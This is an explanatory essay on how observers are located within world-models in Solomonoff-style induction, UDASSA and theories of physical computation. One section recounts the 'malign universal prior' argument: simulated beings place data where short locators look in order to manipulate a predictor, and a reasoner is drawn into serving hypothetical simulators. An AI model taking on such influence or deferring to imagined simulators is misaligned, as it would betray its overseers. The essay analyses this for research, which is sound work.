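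B could also find the register from its contents, by storing the first few readings and searching for a register that received them. If the readings were random, about 100 bits of them would narrow 10^30 registers down to about one. Storing the readings therefore takes about as many bits as storing the register's number in the list. Real cameras often record similar scenes, so in practice B would have to store more.

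### From a place to a stream of data

Knowing the robot's cubic metre isn't enough to predict a percept, because it contains motors, cables and perhaps the lemon as well as the register. Specifying a point in that cubic metre to the nearest micrometre takes about 60 bits. Listing the positions of all 24 memory cells would take 1,440 bits, but if the cells form an evenly spaced row, B can give the two ends of the row for 120 bits and calculate the rest.

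B then has to turn the states of these cells into a reading. Three bits are enough to choose among the six possible orders of red, green and blue. B must also specify how often the camera updates the register. If W contains only particles, B also needs code to calculate a voltage from their positions, and this code alone could easily be longer than the 326-bit address.

Hutter's s covers all of this, including the direction the observer faces and what it can perceive. He uses a video camera as his example of an observer to avoid modeling a human. For a person, the number of bits needed to extract the data is unknown, because nobody can yet write down which physical states are the data or how to read them.

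### Larger universes and longer laws

The length of an address grows with the logarithm of the universe's volume, so doubling the volume adds one bit, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten. If the whole universe were 10^100 times as large as the part we can observe, the locator would need another 332 bits. Hutter calls such additions tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories, and uses this to defend theories in which people live at an unremarkable spot in a vast universe.

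The 332 bits are a tiny share of the program's length, but under a prior that halves with every bit, they reduce the weight of a particular pair of programs by a factor of 10^100. If the theory with the larger universe correctly predicts 332 yes-or-no observations to which its rival assigns even odds, this evidence cancels the reduction.

In an infinite universe, a code can give every place a finite address, but the addresses can be arbitrarily long. Places far from the chosen origin generally have longer addresses, so the number of bits needed to locate an observer depends on where the origin is.

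Hutter's comparison of the old models of the solar system shows how a shorter law can require a longer locator. The data are the astronomical tables available in 1600. A model with the Earth at the centre describes the planets' apparent motions almost directly. A model with the Sun at the centre has simpler laws, but the locator s has to convert its positions into directions as seen from a moving Earth.

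Suppose the Earth-centred model takes 3,000 bits for its laws and 200 for s, while the Sun-centred model takes 2,000 and 700. The totals are 3,200 and 2,700, so the Sun-centred model is preferred. If the Sun-centred model needed a more complicated conversion and its s took 1,300 bits, its total would be 3,300, and the Earth-centred model would be preferred by 100 bits. Longer laws reduce the total if they save more bits in s than they add to q. In the second case, the Sun-centred model would still have the lower total if the Earth-centred model made enough mistakes to need a correction table of more than 100 bits.

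### Starting from the observer

Hutter assumes an objective world with the observer somewhere in it. Müller (2017) drops this assumption in *Law without law*, the first version of algorithmic idealism, which starts from the observer's state instead. It represents that state as a string of bits and gives each possible next bit the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to it, normalised so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rule does not involve a universe, so the observer has no location in one to specify. As *Realism about the external world* summarises the view, "You are an unembedded pattern." Müller takes these probabilities to be the actual chances of what happens next rather than the observer's degrees of belief.

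A locator appears again when the observer tries to explain the data. Müller proves that, with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of the next bit will converge to those given by a computable rule μ, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. A short program might simulate a world and read the observer's bits from one part of it, using what Müller calls a locator function. If the simulation takes 16,000 bits and the locator 400, K(μ) is at most about 16,400. Müller's theory therefore favours worlds with simple laws and short locators, much as Hutter's criterion does. In Müller's theory, though, the locator is part of a useful description of the data, and the observer has no true position for it to identify.

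A guaranteed probability of 2^(−16,400) is extremely small, and Müller doesn't know whether the chances always converge to some computable rule. The theorem helps explain why simple worlds should be more common than complicated ones, but it gives weaker support for the claim that any particular world will appear.

The same simulated world can contain other observers, each with their own locator. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her world. Her world's laws give probabilities for what Bob's brain will record next, but Bob's own chances depend only on Bob's state. Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as Bob's state grows, provided that Bob survives and never forgets. They may differ greatly while Bob's state contains much less information than the laws and Bob's locator together. If the laws and locator take 16,400 bits, a robot with one 24-bit reading has far too little information.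 It would need nearly 700 readings, with no repetition among them, to reach that length. Müller argues for this threshold but does not prove it.

Kelvin McQueen, the realist in the adversarial collaboration, objects that it is unclear what these are chances of. If a self moves from one state to another, there must be a definite number of selves, and some states might have no self in them. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and without a world it can't be continuity in space and time. Müller replies that "What will happen to me next?" is a basic question that needs no definition of "me", and that physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. The comparison only partly supports him, because physicists can check quantum probabilities against shared records, while the cases that motivate his theory, such as waking up as a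 copy in a computer simulation, leave no such records.

Müller's approach has its own version of the anvil problem. He imagines that Alice and Bob see a meteorite approaching, with a 99% chance of hitting Bob. Alice should expect to see Bob die. But Müller's rule always gives Bob another bit, so Bob's own future cannot include that death. Müller suspects that this odd result comes from his model's simplifying assumption that observers never forget anything. He leaves what Bob would experience to a future version of the theory that allows memories to disappear.

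## How location costs weigh one observer against another

Hutter counts the bits in a locator to choose between theories for a single observer, but the same count can compare observers. If one robot's data take 400 bits to locate in a world and another's take 410, a prior that halves with each additional bit gives the first robot's data 1,024 times the weight of the second's. In a theory called UDASSA, this ratio is the odds of being the first robot rather than the second.

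### A weight for every moment of experience

The letters stand for the universal distribution and the "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution weights programs by length, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and gives an object x the total weight

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that output x

In UDASSA, x describes an observer-moment, a piece of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under the self-selection assumption, people should reason as if their present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, each with probability proportional to m(x).

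In *UD + ASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney (2005) explained the theory to an email list about the idea that everything possible exists. His *Summary of UDASSA* states it in one sentence, "You are more likely to be a high measure information object," where measure means m(x). Finney admitted that this seems to allow that you could be a table or the number 3, and proposed comparing only objects that resemble people in nature and complexity.

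According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on the same list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote two essays in 2021 examining the universal distribution and its use in UDASSA.

Like Müller's theory, UDASSA starts from the observer's state, but it doesn't assign probabilities to what that observer will experience next. Dai illustrated the gap with a person who is copied today and whose copy is copied tomorrow, which makes three people. The person might expect to end up as the original with a probability of one half, because only the first copying involved them, or one third, because there are three candidates. UDASSA gives a weight to each of the three resulting moments of experience, but it has no rule for which one continues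 the life of the person before the copying.

Finney suspected that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe (the world program W) and one that selects an observer in it (the bridge program B). Carlsmith found it plausible that the shortest programs do both jobs, but doubted that they do so in separate stretches of code. If the bits that encode the laws of physics also happened to work as an address, the observer at that address would need almost no separate locator. The calculations below assume that the two parts are separate.

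### Copies, landmarks and infinite worlds

Suppose one world contains a single robot with a 400-bit locator, and an equally simple world contains 1,024 copies of it, each with a 400-bit locator too. The copies' combined weight, leaving out the factor for the world program, is

1,024 × 2^(−400) = 2^(−390)

Together, 1,024 copies of a robot with equally long locators weigh as much as one robot with a locator 10 bits shorter. Suppose a robot can't tell whether it is in the world with the copies or in an equally probable world with only one robot, whose locator is as long as each copy's. It should give odds of 1,024 to 1 that it is one of the copies.

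This result depends on the format of the locator. If the locator uses coordinates, adding copies doesn't make any address longer. But if it lists all the robots and then picks one by number, each of the 1,024 copies needs an address 10 bits longer than a lone robot's. Their combined weight is then 1,024 × 2^(−410), or 2^(−400), the same as a lone robot's.

Philosophers dispute a similar choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she must say how probable heads is. If all three possible wakings have locators of the same length, the answer is one third. If the locator picks from a list of the wakings that actually happen, each waking after tails needs an extra bit and weighs half as much, so the answer is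 one half. Carlsmith pointed out that advocates of UDASSA tend to assume the first format without showing that it is shorter.

Locators in the same world can also differ in length. Carlsmith imagined identical people in numbered rooms, each located by a room number written in binary. On the computer in his example, every extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than room 1, so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10. By the same logic, an observer next to a simple landmark should get more weight than an identical observer in empty space. Christiano expected a supermassive black hole to make little difference, because the program would first have to define one, but he accepted that landmarks that are very easy to specify would matter.

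Unequal weights are useful in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people share someone's experiences, that person can't assign the same positive probability to being each of them, because the total would be infinite. Unequal weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can add up to 1. If every locator marks its own end, so that no locator is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most 1. The combined weight of all the observers in an infinite universe is therefore no greater than the weight of its world program.

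Some supporters hope that weighting observers by locator length also deals with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of particles and briefly have exactly the experiences of some ordinary person. A universe that lasts long enough might contain far more of these brains than ordinary people. Whether ordinary people still outweigh them depends on how much longer the brains' locators are, which nobody has worked out. Suppose there are 2^40 brains for one ordinary person. If each brain's locator is 60 bits longer than the person's, the brains together have 2^(−20) of the person's weight, about a millionth. If their locators are only 30 bits longer, they have 1,024 times the person's weight.

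### Branches of a quantum universe

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Each branch has an amplitude, and the Born rule gives the chance of seeing an outcome as the square of the amplitude's size. If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their chances are 0.36 and 0.64.

Suppose W computes all the branches and B has to pick one. If B contains a routine that converts random bits into a branch, selecting each with a probability equal to its Born weight, then specifying a branch of weight w takes about log₂(1/w) bits. A branch with a weight of 1/8 corresponds to one in eight of the possible bit strings, so three bits are enough to specify it. Its share of the observers' weight is 2^(−3), the same as its Born weight.

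This calculation yields the Born rule because the rule is built into the sampling routine. B could instead select branches in proportion to the unsquared amplitudes, which would give the two outcomes chances of about 0.43 and 0.57. Christiano answered that we can use evidence to choose between sampling routines, just as we use it to choose between laws of physics. If someone repeats the measurement 1,000 times and gets the first outcome 360 times and the second 640 times, specifying the results takes about 14 more bits with the unsquared routine than with the squared one. The squared routine therefore gives these results about 17,000 times as much weight.

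One reader objected that this does not derive the Born rule, but Christiano had not claimed that it did. He regarded the rule as no more mysterious than any other law. There is some independent reason to think the squared routine is simpler. Under the equation that governs quantum systems, the squares always add up to the same total, whereas a program that used the unsquared amplitudes would have to keep rescaling them. Randall (2014) also combines Solomonoff's ideas with quantum probabilities in a doctoral thesis, but relies on an existing proof of the rule by the mathematician Andrew Gleason and uses the algorithmic approach to defend that proof's one unproved assumption.

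Branching also differs from ordinary copying. *The Anthropic Trilemma* points out that if a person splits into a trillion quantum copies that later merge, the total quantum measure is the same at the end. If an engineer instead makes a trillion ordinary copies and the locator uses coordinates, the total weight is a trillion times as large until the copies merge.

### Data placed where short locators look

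In 2016 Christiano argued that if places with short locators carry more weight, intelligent beings could take control of those places. Mark Xu restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose people use Solomonoff's predictor to forecast the robot's camera data, and an important decision depends on the forecast. One program that fits the data so far simulates our universe and reads the camera. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have deliberately copied the camera's data into a place with a short locator.

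Some universes with inhabitants may have very short programs. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He estimates that a program containing its rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals might fit into about 16 bytes, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000. Once the inhabitants understood their physics, they could work out which cells the shortest reading instructions would select and take control of those cells.

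They would then simulate other universes, look for people who rely on the predictor, and write the data those people are about to see. As long as the bits were correct, the predictor would keep giving weight to their universe's program. When a decision depended on the next bit, they could write a false one to influence it in their favor. A built-in instruction to start lying would make the program longer, but this program doesn't need one because its inhabitants decide to lie.

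The inhabitants' program can outweigh the straightforward one only if it saves bits somewhere, and the likeliest place is the locator. In the earlier example, our universe takes 16,000 bits and the observer's locator 400, a total of 16,400. If the inhabitants try out universes at random, favouring simple ones in the same way, finding ours still costs about 16,000 bits. But they can ignore every place where nobody is using the predictor for anything important. Suppose it takes them 150 bits to pick the robot's camera from the places that are left. With 128 bits for their own universe and its reading instruction, the total is

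128 + 16,000 + 150 = 16,278 bits

That is 122 bits less than the straightforward program, so the inhabitants' version would have 2^122 times its weight. If picking out the camera took 300 bits, the straightforward program would be 28 bits shorter and would dominate. These numbers are illustrative. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, and that between one in a million and one in a billion users of the predictor have a version that favours the inhabitants' universe. The inhabitants would save 30 to 40 bits by ignoring everyone else.

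Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's essay, also traced the problem to bridge rules. She told a story about a being that wakes without memories in front of seven wizards, who summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world's physics, but not why it is itself rather than one of the wizards or a milkmaid in a nearby village. It then realises that people in some simpler universe might simulate this world and make the being's point of view especially easy to read. This would explain its location better than physics does, so the being starts working for the simulators. In Kosoy's view, any sufficiently powerful reasoner is open to this kind of influence if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own percepts.

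### Could the inhabitants succeed?

In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Michael Cohen doubted that the inhabitants of a simulated universe would deliberately influence the output of the program running it. They can't observe the tape that the program prints on, so they can't tell from anything in their universe which cells the program reads. On the type of machine Cohen considered, for every program that prints a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0. If the inhabitants believe that someone is running their universe because its output has matched real data so far, they also have good reason to leave everything as it is.

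Christiano replied that they would lose some bits through their ignorance but could still succeed. Even a civilisation that made the attempt with only 1% probability would lose less than 7 bits. It could also write the same message in many places, for example in the most energetic events in its universe or in clumps of matter the size of stars. A camera on Earth is also hard to locate, because the people who installed it did not choose a place that a short program could find. If our physics were the Game of Life, a file on a hard disk would be a scattered pattern of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need much more code to read it than to read a single cell chosen for its simple address.

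This reply seems right about the principle, but the sizes are still unknown. Cohen also suggested a program that restricts itself to data behind important decisions without simulating any inhabitants, so nobody in it could lie. Christiano thought this program would be longer than one for a simple universe, because it would have to contain a definition of the universal prior. Cohen expected the inhabitants' program to need a similar addition, but neither of them calculated its length.

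The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but those people would prefer programs that give answers quickly. They would therefore give very little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful.

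A commenter replied that the inhabitants would not need an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which of them it will trust without replicating the government. The commenter also defended reasoning about ideal predictors, since theorists regularly work out an ideal case and then correct for its differences from reality. nostalgebraist answered that some ideal cases are misleading no matter how close reality comes to them. For example, a model of airflow that omits the thin layer of slowed air around a wing will get the forces on the wing badly wrong, even though the layer takes up almost no space.

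Xu considers two changes to the predictor that might help. One is to penalise slow programs, though fast programs could still contain or set up slower ones. The other is to choose the universal computer by some precise historical detail that would take outsiders a lot of computation to simulate. They then wouldn't know which version of the prior to aim at, and would lose most of the 30 to 40 bits they had saved.

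In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he had before, though he still has many reservations. He notes that Solomonoff's predictor does not expect to be running on a computer, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it. He thinks this mistake could allow manipulation. A commenter expected the argument to fail once someone tried to state it formally, and added that it might not apply to the approximation that any real robot would use.

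### Probability or concern

UDASSA's weights depend on the choice of universal computer. LessWrong's *UDASSA* explains that the theory is universal because its weights differ from those of any other sampling assumption by at most a factor that depends on that assumption's complexity. But this factor can be large. If one computer makes the first robot's locator 10 bits shorter than the second's, and another makes it 10 bits longer, the odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first robot to 1,024 to 1 against. If the two robots have identical experiences, no amount of data can correct these odds, as with the moving and frozen patterns in the ring.

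Finney acknowledged another problem in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005). Dai had asked about halting oracles, hypothetical devices that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. The universal distribution gives them a probability of zero, so Finney accepted that people should adopt it as the basis of reality only if they are certain such devices can't exist.

Even with an agreed computer, it is unclear what the weights mean. Carlsmith used a bet to test the idea that they are probabilities. A person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, each time with no memory of any other waking. On Carlsmith's example computer, room 1 has three times the weight of room 2, so its probability would be 75%. At each waking, the person can accept a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70, or $5, so the person accepts both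 times and loses $40 overall.

Dai suggested that the weights might instead measure how much someone cares about each observer-moment. The bet is then consistent, because a person who cares three times as much about what happens in room 1 as in room 2 may accept a loss in room 2 for a gain in room 1. But weights that measure concern need not follow the lengths of programs, since people's values may be more complicated. Carlsmith also found such unequal concern hard to defend ethically. The number 100 has seven binary digits, so the person in room 100 would count for 1/729 as much as the person in room 1. In his example, someone gives the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100.

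### A computer two atoms thick

In 2011, Christiano used UDASSA to answer a puzzle about simulated people. A computer two atoms thick simulates a person, and someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the simulation. If every separate computer counts once, the slicing doubles the person's weight although the person notices nothing, and it is hard to say when the doubling happens. Christiano answered that the thick computer already counted double before the slicing, because a locator could point to either of its layers.

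On this view, a computer's thickness affects how much the person simulated on it counts. Dai asked whether someone on the thick computer would be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether to end the simulation. Both options halve that person's weight, but most people would much prefer the move.

One reader proposed a different locator, which finds the computer once and then follows it as an object, like the bridge rule that followed the robot's register. If the computer loses a layer, this locator follows what remains and the weight hardly changes, so thickness no longer matters. If the computer splits in two, the locator needs one more bit to specify which half to follow. Each half then has half the original weight, so slicing still adds no weight overall.

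Carlsmith replied to all such proposals that nobody knows which locator is shortest. The shortest one might select atoms, whole computers or patterns of cause and effect. If it selects places where a certain program is running, the person's weight depends on whether two layers of atoms that go through the same steps together are running that program once or twice.

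## When a physical process counts as running a computation

A bridge rule that locates the robot by its program needs a test for whether a physical process runs that program. If the test is too lenient, the rule also returns readings from rocks and puddles, and if it is too strict, the rule misses the robot. We also need such a test to apply Chalmers's proposed law linking experience to functional organization, and before we can ask whether two layers of atoms run a program once or twice. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is one attempt to supply it.

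### A rock that alternates between A and B

The most permissive test is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes. Under this account, a physical system performs a computation if someone can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the steps match. Whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the system must go from a physical state that maps to the first to one that maps to the second. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed this account in the 1960s, and in 1988 he showed how easily a system can satisfy it.

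A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warms in the sun from 10°C to 11, 12 and then 13. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to A, and 11 and 13 to B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the automaton. If we instead map 10 and 11 to A, and 12 and 13 to B, the same rock has gone through A, A, B, B. There are 2^4, or 16, ways to map the four temperatures to the two states, and each gives a different sequence.

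Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Anyone can therefore label its states over any period, in order, with the states of any automaton that takes no input. He used this to argue against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program, since every rock would then have a mind. If a bridge rule allowed any such labeling, every rock would count as running the robot's program, with whatever readings the person who drew up the mapping chose to include.

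### Steps that did not happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping reproduces only one run of the automaton. A system runs a program only if it would also have taken the right steps in other circumstances. The rock fails in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun when the rock was at 11 degrees, the rock would not have reached 12, so its steps are not reliable. And if the automaton has further states C and D, which alternate but never came up that morning, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

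*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic. A system that once went through states we can label "3 × 3 = 9" does not count as multiplying unless it would also give the right answers for other numbers.

Chalmers then showed that an object slightly more complex than a rock can pass this test. It needs a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A wristwatch with a rotating ring around its face has both. With the ring in position 1, successive ticks map to A, B, A, B, and with the ring in position 2, they map to C, D, C, D. If someone had set the ring to position 2 instead of position 1, the watch would have gone through C and D in the right order, so the mapping also covers steps that did not happen. The same method works for every finite automaton without inputs, provided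 that the clock and dial have enough states.

Chalmers concluded that such automata, which take no input, are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, whereas the robot's program does one thing after reading "yellow" and another after reading "grey". The watch keeps ticking whatever anyone shows it. But an object that merely records its inputs can still qualify as running an automaton that responds to them. After ten yes-or-no inputs, the recorder is in one of 1,024 different states, and a mapping can give each state whatever label the automaton requires.

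Chalmers compares a simple machine that always outputs zero with a far more complicated one that tests whether numbers are prime but also outputs zero whatever it finds. If the simple machine has a recorder and a dial, it counts as running the prime-testing program, although it never tests any numbers.

The requirement about other circumstances can also exclude too much. Suppose an engineer cuts a wire that the robot's program would have used only if the lemon had looked grey. The lemon looks yellow, so the wire would have carried no current anyway, and the register fills exactly as before. Under a strict version of Chalmers's test, the program is no longer running, so the bridge rule returns no reading. Tim Maudlin raised this difficulty about conscious experience in 1989, asking how an idle part could make a difference to it. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued from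 a weaker version of Putnam's result, under which every open system goes through the same series of states as a given program over a limited time.

In his 1996 paper, Chalmers held that the possibility of acting differently is part of what makes something a cognitive system, and that a videotape of his life would not be one. He mentioned Maudlin's argument but thought it needed a detailed treatment. The possibility of acting differently is a reasonable condition for having a mind, but it seems too strong a condition for having data in a register. A designer could relax it by requiring only that the steps leading to the register respond correctly to a range of lights.

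### Separate parts that affect one another

To exclude the recorder, Chalmers replaced simple states with states made up of components, like the cells in a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and each region must change as the program requires for every combination of states the regions could be in.

Suppose a program has two components, X and Y, which swap values at every step. Two recorders, one in region 1 and one in region 2, each store the history of their own region. Region 1 is meant to represent X, and region 2 to represent Y. Region 1's current state determines its next state, whatever region 2 contains. But X's next value should be 0 if Y is now 0, and 1 if Y is now 1. No label for region 1's next state can be right in both cases, so the recorders do not run the program.

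They could run it if each region copied the full contents of every region at each step. With three components, the contents would triple at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps. With 24 components, they would be 63 trillion times as large after ten steps. Chalmers accepted that such a system would be a false positive under his definition, but doubted that it could physically exist. He suggested that a further condition might exclude it, such as requiring the same kind of causal mechanism behind every instance of a step.

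Chalmers also acknowledged a more practical problem with the rule about separate regions. Ordinary computers use virtual memory, which moves data to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its current location. A component stored this way has no fixed region, so the rule, read strictly, would exclude many machines that plainly run programs. Chalmers proposed treating such a machine as running a more complicated program that includes the pointers, then relating that program to the original mathematically.

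But the protection disappears if the components may overlap freely, because someone can label the states of the whole system first and then define X and Y from the labels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar result by Sutter and colleagues about neural networks. Under fairly mild assumptions, a network matches any algorithm if the mapping can transform the network's internal states in arbitrarily complicated ways before dividing them into components. The paper treats this as a stronger form of Putnam's argument and considers allowing only a narrower class of transformations.

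### Causes, functions and information

A causal account excludes the rock because the sun, not the rock's earlier temperature of 10 degrees, caused it to reach 11 degrees. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) states a recent version, in which intervening on the parts of a system must make systematic differences to its later states. If an engineer forces one of the robot's memory cells to a high voltage, the memory's later states should change as the program requires.

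But rocks have causal structure too, so a causal account implies that they perform some computations, though not every computation. Chalmers accepted this because a rock's computations would be trivial. Trivial computations elsewhere are not a problem for a bridge rule that searches for one complicated program.

Gualtiero Piccinini wanted an account of computation that excludes rocks and stomachs. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), he defined a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, where a string is a sequence of symbols. On this mechanistic account, rocks don't compute because they lack organised parts that perform functions. A stomach has such parts, but its function is to break down particular chemicals, whereas a computation could use any material with enough distinguishable states.

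Because each part has a function, it can malfunction. If a fault makes a calculator answer 10 to 3 × 3, a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed something other than multiplication, while the mechanistic account implies that it has made an error. On the mechanistic account, the robot with one stuck memory cell is still running its program, though badly, so a bridge rule can keep returning its readings despite the damage.

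The drawback is that the test now depends on what counts as a function. If functions come only from designers or natural selection, a Boltzmann brain has none, because it forms by chance, and a rule that uses this test would not count it as running any program. Someone who worries about being such a brain would see this as a false negative, and could reasonably object that a system's history should not determine what it is computing now.

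In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini took a different approach, based on information. The central condition of their "robust mapping account" is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to (*Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*).

The rock fails because its temperature carries more information than the automaton's state. Suppose the rock passes through 1,000 different temperatures, one per step, while the automaton alternates between A and B. Knowing that the automaton is in state A narrows the step down to 500 possibilities, while knowing the rock's temperature identifies the exact step, which is about nine more bits of information. In a working memory cell, by contrast, the high voltage is the same at step 3 as at step 503. The wristwatch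 fails for the same reason as the rock, since its hands show which tick it is.

This condition excludes mappings that lump unrelated states together. But it would also exclude a real chip if applied to every atom in it, because heat and wear reveal roughly how long the chip has been running. The account avoids this by letting the mapping use the states of subsystems, such as the voltages of the chip's cells. Someone still has to choose the subsystem, and specifying that choice in a bridge rule takes bits. A planet orbiting its star also appears to count as an alternating automaton if one half of the orbit maps to A and the other to B, so some very simple false positives may remain.

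Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that the account also sorts mappings into three grades: a mapping that only matches the steps is weak, one that meets the information condition is robust, and a robust mapping is strong if an agent can also use the system to compute something. Kersten admires the book but wonders whether it makes the mechanistic account obsolete. For the robot's purposes, the information condition determines which physical states belong together, while the mechanistic account determines what counts as an error.

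### A table of 1,000 bits

Another way to exclude the rock is to limit how complicated the mapping can be. Suppose a two-state automaton receives the result of a coin toss at every step, and changes state on heads but not on tails. Over 1,000 steps it can go through 2^1000 different series of states. To match one of them to the rock's 1,000 temperatures, someone has to write a table that gives A or B for each temperature, and this generally takes

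log₂(2^1000) = 1,000 bits

If a real memory cell runs the automaton, a decoder has to specify where the cell is and that a voltage above one volt means B. If this takes 100 bits, the decoder will still be 100 bits long after a million steps. Under a prior that halves with each added bit, the cell's decoder starts with 2^900 times the weight of the rock's table. The table also has no entry for step 1,001. The philosopher Jack Copeland similarly objected that whoever draws up Putnam's mappings has to know the computation's results beforehand.

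*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) turned this idea into a criterion. It requires rival interpretations of a system to cover steps that did not happen, then ranks them by their Kolmogorov complexity. *Re: Is the universe computable* (Finney, 2004) had already applied a similar idea to simulated universes. On that view, running a program is a matter of degree, and a simulated universe gets more weight if a shorter program can locate it in ours.

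A limit on length works well against the table, but not against a decoder that does the computing itself. If the automaton just alternates, "even temperatures mean A" is a very short rule. For any longer program without inputs, the decoder can read the rock's temperature, work out how many steps have passed since dawn, and run the program for that many steps. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show that a trivial system can "simulate" a universal computer with an unrestricted encoder and decoder.

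The trick adds especially little length to a bridge rule that locates the robot by its program, because the rule already contains the program. Running it in place of the rock takes only a few more bits. But a rock has no camera, so the decoder would also have to store the readings, at 24 bits each if they follow no pattern. After 1,000 readings, the decoder would be 24,000 bits longer. A preference for shorter rules therefore helps exclude decoders that make up the percepts, but not those that only supply the computation.

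### Playing chess with a waterfall

The remedy for invented thinking is to limit how much computation the decoder can do. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a waterfall, which turns each possible starting state into some final state. With suitable labels for those states, anyone can interpret the waterfall as choosing chess moves. To actually use it for chess, someone would need to turn a chess position into a starting state for the water, then read a good move from the final state. Aaronson expects that any method for doing this would have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall can be replaced by an equally good one that does not use it and needs about the same time and memory.

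Complexity theorists compare two problems by asking whether someone with a fast way to solve one could use it to solve the other, with a translator converting between them. If the translator is powerful enough to solve both problems itself, the comparison always succeeds and is uninformative. They therefore restrict the translator, for example to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that memory would be a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is informative only if the translator is too weak to perform either of them.

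Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, put such limits into a general definition. Let y be a state of the abstract machine and φ(y) the set of physical states that stand for it. Let g be the machine's law and f the physical system's law. The system emulates the machine if, over any period,

f(φ(y)) is contained in φ(g(y))

If the system starts in any physical state that stands for y, it must end in one that stands for whatever y should become. The sets of physical states that stand for different machine states must not overlap. The condition covers every physical state in φ(y), including ones that never occur, so it includes Chalmers's requirement. The rock alone fails because its next temperature also depends on the sun, but a system that includes the sun is more like a clock.

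Wolpert and Korbel ask which machines a given system emulates, and often there are infinitely many. A universal computer can run any program p once it is loaded, so the computer emulates p under a mapping restricted to the states in which p is loaded. A bridge rule therefore also has to require that the computer be in one of those states now. Without this condition, the rule would count even an idle laptop as running the robot's program.

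To keep the encoder and decoder from doing the computation themselves, they suggest requiring both to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This excludes a decoder that needs exponential time, but a decoder could still run a polynomial-time program itself, and the robot's program may well be one. Wolpert and Korbel worry that the limit may be too strict when the emulated machine is more powerful than a polynomial-time one, and they suggest letting the encoder and decoder match the machine's power in such cases. But a decoder that powerful could do the machine's computation itself, which Aaronson's stricter rule is meant to prevent.

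### An encrypted robot

Encryption makes it harder to say what a limit on the decoder should measure. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Someone who sees every voltage in the computer but lacks the key can't feasibly work out what the data are, as long as the encryption is secure.

jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, asks whether a conscious program would still be conscious if it ran in this form. If the key is beside the computer, the encryption seems to be just another layer of software. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, and neither should moving it a light-year away in small steps or finally destroying it. jessicata concludes that the encrypted program is probably conscious even if nobody has the key, and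 that nobody could then efficiently work out its mental states from the physical facts. One can resist this by denying that the program was conscious in the first place, or by holding that the key matters.

The same problem arises for the robot's readings, so it doesn't depend on consciousness. Suppose the robot's program runs in encrypted form with a 256-bit key. A decoder with the key built in is fast and only 256 bits longer than one without it, so limits on the decoder's length and running time would still accept the encrypted robot. But a bridge rule that has to find the program by searching the modelled world might need to try up to 2^256 keys, which no physical computer could do, so a limit on the search would miss the robot. Solomonoff's predictor can ignore this difference because it has unlimited computing power.

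### Several programs in one machine

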